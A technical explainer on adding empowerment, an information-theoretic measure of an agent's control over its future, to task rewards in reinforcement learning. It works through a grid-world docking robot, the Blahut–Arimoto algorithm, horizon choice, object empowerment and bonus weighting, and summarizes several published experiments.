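# Combining empowerment with task rewards in reinforcement learning

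## Task reward, empowerment and the reason for combining them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The *task reward*, also called extrinsic reward, defines the job the agent is meant to do. *Empowerment* measures how much the agent's actions could influence its own future, regardless of the job. Researchers combine the two mainly to speed up learning, because an agent often collects no task reward until it happens to find a way to do the job, whereas empowerment has a value in every situation from the start. Adding empowerment can also discourage the agent from finishing the job, since finishing usually means giving up options.

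### The task reward in a grid world

As an example, a robot must reach a charging dock in a building whose floor is a grid of square cells. The dock is at the end of one of several dead-end corridors that lead off an open hall. At each step the robot can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Moving onto the dock earns a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt; every other action earns 0.

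This grid is a small *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of all rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of $\gamma$:

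$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$$

The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that reaches the dock on its tenth move has a return of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, while one that arrives on its fifth has a return of 0.66, so discounting gives shorter routes higher returns.

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state. For the best possible policy it satisfies Bellman's equation,

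$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] \Big),$$

which means that a state is worth the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The cell beside the dock has a value of 1, the next cell back 0.9, the one behind that 0.81, and so on. A robot with these numbers would only have to climb them.

Suppose the robot starts training ten cells from the dock in a straight line and picks among its five actions at random. The chance that its first ten moves take it there is one in $5^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Longer routes improve the odds, but until one of them succeeds, every attempt returns 0 and no policy looks better than any other. Such a reward is called *sparse*. The usual remedy, as Yu and colleagues describe it, is to reward closeness to the goal, which requires a suitable measure of distance for each new task. Rewarding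 a short straight-line distance, for instance, could keep the robot stuck against the wall nearest the dock.

### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Empowerment comes from information theory. The *mutual information* between two random variables is the amount by which observing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here the entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. If $X$ is the input to a communication line and $Y$ is the output, their mutual information depends partly on how often the sender uses each input. The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any distribution over inputs can produce, so it depends only on the line.

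In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this idea to action. They were looking for a general utility function that nobody would have to redesign for each agent and task. In their scheme the input is a sequence of $n$ actions, the output is the agent's sensor reading $n$ steps later, and the environment is the line between them. Where the sensor reports the full state, as on the grid, empowerment is

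$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s).$$

The number $n$ is the *horizon*. The maximum runs over everything the agent could do, so $E_n(s)$ depends on the state and the environment, not on how the agent currently behaves.

In a world without chance the formula reduces to counting, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show in a short derivation. Each action has one certain result, so the action leaves no doubt about the next state and $H(S' \mid A) = 0$. The mutual information is then simply $H(S')$, and entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. For the robot, one step ahead:

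| Where the robot stands | Distinct results of its five actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| Inside a corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Empty dead end | 2 | 1 bit |

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv mapped empowerment over a 10 × 10 maze and found one-step values between 1 and 2.32 bits.

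Empowerment here depends only on how many distinct results the actions can produce. In the dead end, four of the five actions leave the robot where it is. If it chose all five equally often, it would stay with probability 4/5 and leave with probability 1/5, and its actions would carry only 0.72 bits of information into the next state. They carry the maximum of 1 bit when the robot leaves half the time.

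### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

On a slippery floor, one action can lead to several cells, and different actions can lead to the same cell. The cell where the robot ends up no longer shows for certain which action it took, so the mutual information falls, even if the robot can still reach as many cells. Empowerment would be zero if every action led to the same random mix of outcomes. If the way out of the dead end is icy and an attempt to leave succeeds only half the time, empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.32 bits, although two cells are still reachable.

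Uncertainty about the starting point has a similar effect. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent with four moves on an endless grid. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows its position and none if it does not.

Once there is noise, counting no longer works and the maximum has to come from a search over action probabilities. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto devised independently in 1972. It starts from any distribution that gives every action some probability, because it can never revive an action that starts at zero. It then alternates two steps, here in the notation of Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, for a horizon of one:

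1. Work out how likely each action is to have caused each outcome. To do this, multiply the action's probability by the chance that it leads to that outcome, then rescale the products so that they sum to one over all actions:
$$q(a \mid s',s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

2. Shift probability towards actions whose outcomes identify them:
$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\log q(a \mid s',s)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\log q(b \mid s',s)\big)}$$

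In the dead end without ice, one round is enough. Each action starts with probability 1/5. If the robot has stayed, it could have taken any of four actions, so $q$ is 1/4 for each of them. Only one action lets it leave, so $q$ is 1 for that action. Rescaling these five numbers to sum to one gives 1/8 for each action that stays and 1/2 for the one that leaves, and this distribution carries the full bit. With ice, the probability of trying to leave converges to 40% over repeated rounds, since an unreliable action carries less information.

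The algorithm is guaranteed to converge, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ over $N$ rounds. The main obstacle is the number of action sequences, because the algorithm needs the outcome probabilities of every one. Five actions make 3,125 sequences at a horizon of five and nearly ten million at a horizon of ten. For large or continuous environments, researchers use learned estimates of empowerment instead, so errors in the estimates also affect what the agent pursues.

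### Having options and using them

The algorithm produces both a number, $E(s)$, and the action distribution that attains it. An agent can base its behavior on either one, and *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) names the two different policies that result. A *capacity-achieving policy* follows the action distribution that attains the maximum at the current state. A *capacity-maximizing policy* treats $E(s)$ as a reward and moves to states where it is high.

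In the empty dead end, a robot following the capacity-achieving policy leaves with probability one half at each step. On open floor it picks each of its five actions with probability 1/5, so it wanders around the building without seeking out the hall. Under the capacity-maximizing policy, the robot walks straight to open floor and gains nothing by moving once it is there. If it stays put, an observer learns nothing from its actions because they are always the same, and the robot uses none of its 2.32 bits of empowerment.

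Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the same contrast with a hiker who can climb to a peak and stay there or take one of many trails down. They call a state's capacity "potential empowerment" and the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours realizes "effective empowerment", and note that authors sometimes conflate the two. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) guards against this by using one symbol for the distribution that estimates empowerment and another for the policy that seeks it.

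Schneider and colleagues trained agents in a grid world on each kind of behaviour, without any task reward, and then trained them further to reach individual goal cells. Both groups needed less data than agents trained from scratch, and the capacity-maximizing group needed the least. This evidence comes from a small world and a simple learning algorithm, but *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two kinds of behaviour at larger scale. It trains one policy to perform many distinguishable skills, uses that policy's success to estimate the empowerment of each state, and trains a second policy to travel to the states with the highest estimates.

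### Why combine them, and what can go wrong

Leibfried and colleagues were motivated by the hypothesis that empowerment should help most at the beginning of training, when the agent's policy is poor. On the grid, before the robot has ever found the dock, the task reward is the same for everything it does, but empowerment is already higher in the hall than in the dead ends. The hall is also a sensible place to be if the goal could be anywhere. In the 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells.

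Some theory supports this intuition. Ji, Levine and colleagues consider an agent with a set of skills in a world with finitely many states. Each state then gets a random reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states, and the agent picks its best skill. They prove that its average reward is at least about half the mutual information between its skills and its future state, in natural-logarithm units. However, higher empowerment does not always mean better preparation for an unknown reward. In one of their examples, a state from which the agent can reliably reach two places has higher empowerment than one from which it can less reliably reach three, but the second prepares it better.

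The guarantee also requires that the rewards favour no state in advance. Ji and colleagues prove that when rewards do favour some states, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. A fixed task is one such case, because it rewards only a few particular states.

Salge and colleagues warned in their 2013 introduction that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a goal state unless that state is highly empowered. The robot's dock is an extreme case. It stands in a dead end, and because docking ends the attempt, no later action makes any difference, so empowerment there is zero bits. Leibfried and colleagues computed values for a grid world whose goal lies in the lower left. With empowerment alone, the highest values appeared in the upper right. They concede that task reward and empowerment can partly conflict when a task gives high rewards in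 states with few options.

Empowerment can also come from control that is useless for any plausible task. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives an example in which a robot acts to raise a person's empowerment. The person has one of four possible goals, and a board of seven toggles is irrelevant to all of them. Over three steps, the robot's score for giving the person access to the board is still about 5.3 bits higher than for the alternative.

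Empowerment guides an agent by ranking states once the agent has a model of what its actions do nearby, as Salge and colleagues stress. It does not reward exploration, unlike curiosity methods, which reward an agent for learning something new. If the robot learns its model by moving around the building, those moves add to the training it needs.

A designer who wants the early guidance without the conflict must first choose how to measure empowerment, including how many steps ahead to look and which changes in the world count as control. The next choice is how to combine empowerment with the task reward. The simplest method is a weighted sum, $R + \beta E$, in which the *bonus weight* $\beta$ sets how much task reward a bit of empowerment is worth. A designer can instead put both quantities into a single Bellman equation, or set a required level of task performance and let the agent keep as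 much empowerment as that level allows. With any of these methods, the designer must work out whether the agent will stall, that is, remain where many options are open instead of completing the task. If stalling is likely, the designer can keep the early benefit and protect the final result by, for example, confining empowerment to a separate training stage or adding it in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer must then test whether the agent reached the dock with less total experience, including the experience used to estimate empowerment.

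## Choosing how far ahead to look and which outcomes count as control

The empowerment of a state depends on the horizon and on which outcomes the designer counts as control. Changing either one changes which states attract the agent. A poor choice can make empowerment equal in all states, or high in states that do not help with the task.

### The horizon

With a horizon of one step, all cells inside a corridor have the same empowerment, so a robot halfway along it gains no empowerment by moving one cell in either direction. With three steps, the robot can reach seven cells from there, and the number rises only once it is two cells from the hall. Each extra step in the horizon makes the hall raise empowerment one cell deeper into the corridor.

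At very long horizons the differences between cells disappear again. On an empty floor of 10 × 10 cells, no two cells are more than 18 moves apart. With a horizon of 18 steps, the robot can reach all 100 cells from any starting cell, so every cell has an empowerment of $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. Schneider and colleagues mapped a grid world at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and their 32-step map is nearly uniform for this reason.

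In the pre-training experiment, pre-training helped learning less as the horizon got shorter, but it also helped less when the horizon was too long. The best horizon depends on the environment, so a designer would have to search for it in each one.

To avoid that search, Schneider and colleagues propose *discounted empowerment*, which adds up the values for all horizons and gives longer ones less weight. In the notation used so far,

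$$E_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, E_{k+1}(s),$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode (one attempt at the task) and $\lambda$ is a discount of at most 1, separate from the discount factor $\gamma$ on rewards. Once a horizon is long enough for the agent to reach everything from everywhere, its term adds the same amount to every state and no longer affects their order. The ranking then comes from the shorter horizons, and the designer does not need to know in advance which of them matter.

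In a deterministic grid world, performance was sensitive to the horizon $n$ but depended little on $\lambda$, which Schneider and colleagues fixed at 0.95 in all their experiments. When they made the agent's moves unreliable, they used a plain five-step horizon. Discounted empowerment in a noisy world requires a separate maximization over action sequences for each horizon in the sum. In a deterministic world, the agent's reachable cells can be counted one step at a time, which gives the values for all horizons in a single pass.

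The discount also changes the scale of empowerment. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and long episodes, the weights add up to about 20, so discounted empowerment can be about 20 times as large as the value for a single horizon. A designer who adds it to the task reward needs a correspondingly smaller bonus weight $\beta$.

### From one outcome to every outcome

So far the outcome has been the robot's position. Suppose the designer instead counts only whether the robot is on the dock after $n$ steps. From any cell within $n$ moves of the dock, the robot can choose to end up on or off it, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From every other cell, the robot can't reach the dock in time, so its empowerment is zero. This choice of outcome makes empowerment relevant to the task, but only when the robot is near the dock.

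Discounting the horizon turns this step into a slope. For a cell $d$ moves from the dock, only horizons of at least $d$ steps contribute their bit, and in a long episode the sum is

$$E_\lambda(d) \approx \sum_{k=d-1}^{\infty}\lambda^k = \frac{\lambda^{d-1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

This is proportional to the task's value function, $\gamma^{d-1}$. It is therefore a perfect guide, but to compute it the designer needs a model that already contains the route to the dock, which is what the robot had to find.

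Counting every change in the world has the opposite drawback, because it includes changes that don't matter to the task. If outcomes don't depend on chance, each switch that the robot can set independently doubles the number of possible outcomes and adds one bit of empowerment. A board of useless switches can therefore add more empowerment than access to anything the task requires. Most practical methods count something in between, such as the position of an object that the task involves.

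### Object empowerment and the use of tools

Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, call this intermediate choice *object empowerment*. They split the state into the agent, a tool, an object and everything else, and let the outcome $O$ be the state of the object alone:

$$E^{\text{obj}}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

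In a deterministic environment, object empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different places to which the agent can bring the object in $n$ steps. Under this definition, a tool is useful if it increases the agent's object empowerment.

The experiments use two 10 × 10 grid worlds in which a robot must bring a can to a waste bin. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until the can arrives. It can push the can by walking into it, but it needs several steps to reposition itself before pushing in a different direction. It can also acquire a tool called a picker by standing next to it. Once the picker touches the can, the two stay attached, and the robot can swing both to another side in a single step.

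In the first grid world the robot starts without the picker. The best solution takes 15 steps and requires fetching the picker before going to the can, though this looks like a detour. Averaged over all states, six-step object empowerment is 1.4 bits with the picker and 0.6 without it. Rasheed and colleagues trained agents with advantage actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and added empowerment to the task reward as a weighted bonus. One group received a bonus for five-step empowerment over the whole state ($\beta = 0.09$), another for six-step object empowerment with the tool ($\beta = 0.07$), and a third received no bonus.

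The second grid world compares the picker with a broom, which pushes the can without holding it. The robot starts with one of the two tools in hand, and the bonus is three-step object empowerment ($\beta = 0.08$). The table gives the average number of episodes the agents took to converge on the best solution, with standard deviations.

| Task | No bonus | Whole-state empowerment | Object empowerment |
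|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the picker, then move the can | 37,438 ± 3,462 | 31,003 ± 3,803 | 28,841 ± 2,420 |
| Move the can, picker in hand | 15,555 ± 419 | not tested | 11,672 ± 733 |
| Move the can, broom in hand | 52,872 ± 7,742 | not tested | 37,658 ± 4,886 |

In the first task, the whole-state bonus saved 17% of the episodes and the object bonus saved 23%. The difference between them is smaller than either standard deviation over the ten runs. The two bonuses also had different horizons and weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of choosing a different outcome. In the second grid world, object empowerment saved 25% of the episodes with the picker and 29% with the broom. None of these figures includes the experience an agent would need to learn how the world works, because Rasheed and colleagues computed empowerment by counting outcomes under the known rules of the grid.

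The agents' behavior differed more clearly than their learning times. Early in training, agents with either bonus picked up the tool and attached the can sooner than agents without one. The whole-state group reached these steps sooner than the object group but took longer to converge. Rasheed and colleagues suspect that it had trouble with the last part of the task because the bin stands where whole-state empowerment is low.

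The maps of the first grid world show that the horizon determines whether object empowerment favors or discourages the detour to the picker. With one step, object empowerment is 1 bit next to the can and zero everywhere else, so it would draw the robot straight to the can without the picker. With six steps, empowerment is 4.3 bits next to the picker and only 3.6 next to the can, because the robot has enough time to take the picker, reach the can and move it in ways that pushing does not allow.

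Whole-state empowerment attracts the robot to the picker even at one step, because moving the picker changes the world. For the same reason, it doesn't reliably show which tool is better. Its one-step map is the same for the broom and the picker, and the same whether the can is beside the broom or far away. At longer horizons it can even be higher for the broom, because the robot can leave the can and the broom in separate places, which allows more combinations of positions. Three-step object empowerment averages 0.52 bits with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with neither, and agents with the picker learned several times faster.

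Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that high object empowerment may not help with a given task, because the positions it counts may not include the one the task requires. Their measure also depends on a designer choosing the can as the object that matters. If the designer had chosen another movable object, the robot would have been rewarded for playing with that instead.

### Detecting control over a chosen object

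Outside small grids, the agent has to estimate its influence from data. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for robot arms. An arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it, and at the start of training it rarely is. Their measure, causal action influence, is the one-step mutual information between the action and the next state of object $j$ when the agent picks its actions uniformly at random:

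$$C_j(s) = I(A;\, S'_j \mid S=s), \qquad A \sim \text{uniform}$$

They estimate it with a neural network that predicts a normal distribution over the object's position after a given action. For each state, they sample random actions, compute the prediction for each, and average how far the predictions diverge from their mixture. If the object is out of the arm's reach, the predictions are all about the same and the result is close to zero.

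This is a lower bound on one-step empowerment over the object, because it leaves out the search for the best action distribution. In the dead end of the robot's building, uniform actions gave 0.72 bits, while the maximum was 1 bit. The bound is enough to decide whether the agent has any control at all. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if the object's next state depends on the action under any policy, it also does under every policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The bound is less suitable for comparing amounts of control, because the gap between it and true empowerment varies by state.

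As a detector, causal action influence reached an average precision of 0.98 in a simple sliding task and 0.96 in a standard simulation of an arm that picks up and places objects, where a perfect detector would score 1. Checking for physical contact scored 0.78 and 0.77, and a detector based on the attention weights of a neural network scored 0.13 and 0.44. For the arm, the correct answers used for scoring came from a rule of thumb about how far it can move in one step.

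Seitzer and colleagues used the measure to add an exploration bonus, to choose exploratory actions with more predicted influence, and to replay high-influence experience more often. They report that all three uses strongly improved data efficiency on robotic manipulation tasks. Only the bonus changes the agent's reward; the other two change which data it collects or learns from. As with object empowerment, the designer has to supply a state already divided into objects and specify which object matters.

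### Learning from images what is controllable

A camera image does not come divided into objects. Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, used empowerment to decide which parts of an image an agent should represent at all. Their method, InfoPower, compresses each image into a short list of numbers $Z$, from which the agent predicts the future and plans. Since $Z$ is too small to hold everything, the method gives priority to information that the agent's actions affect, measured by

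$$I(A_{t-1};\, Z_t \mid Z_{t-1}) = H(A_{t-1}\mid Z_{t-1}) - H(A_{t-1}\mid Z_t, Z_{t-1}).$$

This quantity is large when the agent's actions are varied and an observer could still work out each action from the states before and after it. InfoPower trains a network, called an inverse model, to predict the action from those two states. More accurate predictions raise the estimate, but an imperfect network can only underestimate the true mutual information, so the estimate is a lower bound, again for a single step.

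Controllable information alone is not enough for many tasks. A driver, for example, cannot control the other cars but has to know where they are. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore also require $Z$ to predict the reward, so that it keeps information about things that the agent cannot influence but that affect its success.

The method also uses the same empowerment term in planning, adding it to the predicted task reward when estimating the value of a state. In the algorithm, this estimate includes only the part of the term that measures the inverse model's accuracy and omits the part that measures the variety of the actions. On its own, the accuracy part would also reward an agent for always doing the same thing, because a constant action is easy to guess even though it conveys no information.

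Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested InfoPower on simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with natural videos playing in the background. Some videos showed a similar robot, which looked controllable but was not. The baselines included Dreamer, which learns by reconstructing whole images, a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, and three methods for ignoring distractions. InfoPower collected up to 20% more reward than the baselines after a million interactions, and the researchers reported 30% higher sample efficiency at 100,000 interactions.

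Most of the comparison with the baselines concerns the representation, but in one test Bharadhwaj and colleagues isolated the bonus by removing empowerment from planning and keeping it in the representation. Performance fell, and the loss was largest in the first 200,000 interactions and in two tasks with sparse rewards, balancing a pole on a cart and catching a ball in a cup. This fits the expectation that empowerment helps most before the agent has found much task reward.

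### Learning a causal graph first

Later methods try to learn explicitly which variables affect which. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, represent these links as a *causal mask*, a table of ones and zeros that specifies which state variables and actions can influence each variable at the next step. Their method, Empowerment through Causal Learning, keeps empowerment apart from the task reward and works in three stages:

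1. The agent collects data and learns a model of the world, a causal mask and a model of the task reward.
2. It explores with a policy that is meant to increase empowerment, and uses the new data to correct the mask and the reward model.
3. It learns the task with the corrected models. Here the task reward is joined by a curiosity bonus with a weight of 1, and empowerment plays no further direct part.

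In the exploration stage, the intended objective is the difference in one-step empowerment between the masked model and the full model, which ignores the mask. Cao and colleagues expand this difference into two entropy terms and a third term that measures how much the two models' predictions diverge, but they optimize only the divergence. The agent therefore pursues a proxy. The two models can disagree about a variable that no action affects, and the divergence would then be large even though the agent has no control over that variable.

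The test environments were a "chemical" world in which the agent changes the colors of linked objects, a tabletop robot arm with movable and fixed objects, a 5 × 5 grid in which heavier objects push lighter ones, and several tasks with camera images. The exploration stage improved the causal graphs most where the links were densest. On the densest chemical graph, the method scored 0.97 on F1, which combines the share of true links found with the share of found links that are true. CDL, an earlier method with the same kind of causal test, scored 0.94, and GRADER, another baseline, scored 0.98. With a different way of learning the mask, the method scored 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a method called REG. On simpler graphs, nearly all methods were close to perfect.

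The version with CDL's causal test also earned the highest task reward in the chemical, tabletop and grid environments, ahead of CDL, REG and two models without a causal mask. However, empowerment may explain little of this advantage. When Cao and colleagues removed the curiosity bonus in the chemical tasks, the agent still went through the empowerment stage but earned only about as much reward as CDL.

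When variables are chosen automatically, the mask may wrongly remove a link, and the agent then plans as if it had no influence there. The curiosity bonus guards against this by rewarding the agent for visiting states where the full model predicts better than the masked one, because the mask has probably left something out in those states.

### Letting the reward select the actions

A causal mask shows what the agent can control, but not whether the task depends on it. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating, from recorded experience, how strongly each state variable and each component of the action, such as the force on one joint, affects the task reward. If a state variable appears irrelevant to the reward, the method creates extra training data by swapping that variable's values between recorded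 transitions. This teaches the agent to rely on the rest of the state instead.

The results for the actions enter the empowerment term. For each component $i$ of the action, with a weight $w_i$ for its effect on the reward, the method in essence computes

$$E_\pi(s) = \sum_i w_i \big[ H(A_i \mid S=s) - H(A_i \mid S=s, S') \big].$$

The agent earns a larger bonus for varied actions whose effects are visible in the next state, particularly if those actions matter for the reward. This bonus replaces the one for random behavior in the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm and has its own weight when the value function is calculated. It looks one step ahead and measures the information conveyed under the current policy, rather than the maximum that defines empowerment. Weighting actions by their relevance to the reward also makes the bonus differ from a measure of general control, as the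 designer intends.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 36 simulated tasks with robot arms, a robotic hand and walking robots, and on a few tasks with camera images. They compared it with SAC and two newer related algorithms, BAC and ACE. Its clearest success was opening a door with a hand that has up to 28 controllable joints, which it did nearly every time after 700,000 steps. The other three algorithms made no significant progress on this task.

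The full method had a higher average return than the version without the empowerment term on all eight walking and reaching tasks where the two were compared. The difference was below 3% on five of them. It was 15% for the running robot HalfCheetah, 19% for a one-legged robot that has to stand, and 25% for one that has to hop, although the hopping returns varied so much between the four runs that the 25% is uncertain. On the standing task, plain SAC reached the same return as the full method, 936. The agent evidently needs some encouragement to vary its actions on that task, but the simpler kind in SAC worked as well as empowerment.

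This method learns which variables are relevant from rewards, so it can learn little before the agent's first success, because the reward has not yet varied. Cao and colleagues report improvements on three robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, so the method can help once some reward arrives. But a designer whose agent may go a long time without any reward still has to name the relevant objects by hand or count a broader range of outcomes as control.

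### A separate horizon for each variable

Different variables also respond at different speeds. If a robot starts an oven, the light inside changes at once and the temperature only after some minutes, so a single short horizon would miss its control over the temperature. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DECHRL*, let the agent learn these delays. Their agent divides a long task into subgoals, learns which variables influence which, and estimates for each variable $i$ the probability $p_i(\tau)$ that an effect appears after $\tau$ steps. It then averages the mutual information between the chosen subgoal $G$ and the later value of that variable over the possible delays:

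$$E_i(s) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{\max}} p_i(\tau)\; I\big(G;\, S^i_{t+\tau} \mid S_t = s\big)$$

Discounted empowerment uses the same horizon weights everywhere, whereas this method gives each variable weights that match its own delay. As in the causal methods above, the mutual information is computed for the agent's current choice of subgoals rather than maximized over all choices. The result scales the updates of the policies that select subgoals, and the agent also trains those policies to complete the subgoals.

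Zhao and colleagues tested their method on modified versions of two grid games, 2D-Minecraft and MiniGrid, in which effects arrive after random delays. In one task, the agent has to gather wood and stone, make a stick and then a stone axe, and use the axe to mine silver ore. With delays of at most four steps, the full method scored 0.99 out of 1 on both the axe and the ore. Removing the empowerment term lowered the scores to 0.83 for the axe and 0.93 for the ore but barely affected the early subgoals. The method's advantage over other methods that divide tasks into subgoals was largest when delays were long and unpredictable. When delays were short and fairly regular, a method that assumes one fixed delay did slightly better on a task that ends in smelting iron. Zhao and colleagues' method requires a state that already consists of separate, meaningful variables and assumes that the agent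 observes every variable that matters.

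## Adding empowerment to the task reward as a weighted bonus

With a weighted bonus, the agent receives at each step

$$r_t = R(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\hat{E}(s_t),$$

where $\hat{E}$ is an estimate of empowerment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards. The results depend on the scale and timing of the bonus, and on what the estimator really measures.

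### The procedure and the choice of units

1. Estimate empowerment in the states the agent visits, by counting outcomes in a small deterministic world or with a neural network elsewhere.
2. Put the estimate on a known scale, for example by dividing it by its running standard deviation.
3. Choose $\beta$, usually by training with several values and comparing the task reward that each agent earns.
4. Add the bonus at every step and update the policy.
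5. Retrain the estimator on the new data, since the changed policy visits different states, and repeat.

Because $\beta$ converts information into task reward, its value depends on the unit of information. Base-2 logarithms give empowerment in bits, while most neural-network code uses natural logarithms, which give *nats*. One bit is 0.693 nats, so a weight of 0.1 per bit corresponds to 0.144 per nat. Copying a weight unchanged from code that uses nats into code that uses bits makes the bonus 44% larger.

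Dividing empowerment by its standard deviation removes the unit, but the weight per bit then depends on how much empowerment varies among the visited states. Also subtracting the mean changes the incentives whenever an attempt can end. Raw empowerment is never negative, so extra steps can only add to the robot's total bonus. After the subtraction, the bonus is negative in a corridor with below-average empowerment, which gives the robot a reason to leave the corridor or dock quickly.

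The bonus also accumulates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives at every step adds up to 100 times its size. At $\beta = 0.01$ per bit, a robot that stands forever on open floor collects a total bonus of 2.32, which is more than the single reward of 1 at the dock. Even a small weight can therefore stop the robot from finishing the task.

### Current state, next state or gain

The formula above rewards the empowerment of the current state. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used this version to train an assistant, except that the bonus was the empowerment of the person it was helping. A designer can instead reward the empowerment of the next state, or the gain from one state to the next. For the robot in the building, the bonuses in bits, before multiplication by $\beta$, are:

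| Bonus | Leaves an empty dead end | Stays in the dead end | Stays on open floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 1 | 1 | 2.32 |
| Next state | 1.58 | 1 | 2.32 |
| Gain | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

With the current-state bonus, leaving and staying earn the same amount at first, and the benefit of leaving appears one step later. Over a whole attempt this delay hardly matters, because

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t E(s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t E(s_t) - E(s_0)\Big).$$

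The robot cannot change $E(s_0)$, so a next-state bonus with weight $\beta$ favors the same policies as a current-state bonus with weight $\beta/\gamma$. The two are equivalent only if the program sets empowerment to zero once the attempt is over. If the program instead treats the dock as an ordinary dead end, the next-state version adds one bit of empowerment for docking.

The gain makes a larger difference. A robot that stands still earns nothing, and one that walks from the hall into a corridor loses reward. The discounted sum of gains is

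$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(E(s_{t+1}) - E(s_t)\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t E(s_{t+1}) - E(s_0).$$

A gain bonus with weight $\beta$ therefore favors the same policies as a next-state bonus with weight $(1-\gamma)\beta$, which is one tenth of $\beta$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Multiplying the next state's empowerment by $\gamma$ in the gain bonus turns it into potential-based shaping, which removes the remaining effect on which policies are favored.

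### Having influence or exerting it

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the capacity-achieving policy serves only to compute empowerment, and the agent acts on another one. Many later programs use a single policy for both and reward each step by

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b)},$$

whose average is the mutual information under the agent's current policy.

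In the dead end, a robot that picks its five actions equally often earns a bonus of 2.32 bits when it leaves and 0.32 bits when it stays, for an average of 0.72 bits. Once it always leaves, its choice no longer varies, so it earns no bonus, even though the dead end still has an empowerment of 1 bit. This kind of bonus rewards varied behavior with visible effects, so it conflicts with any task in which the agent should settle on one best action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "on-policy empowerment" and warns that an agent may stay in a small area and switch among the many states it can reach there.

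### A moving target for the value function

True empowerment stays the same during training, but the estimate changes with every update of the estimator, and on-policy information also changes with the policy. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm fits the value of each state to a target such as

$$R(s,a) + \beta \hat{E}_k(s) + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $k$ counts the estimator's updates. Each update makes the values learned so far slightly wrong. If the estimate rises by $\delta$ in every state of a task that never ends, the correct values rise by $\beta\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $\beta\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

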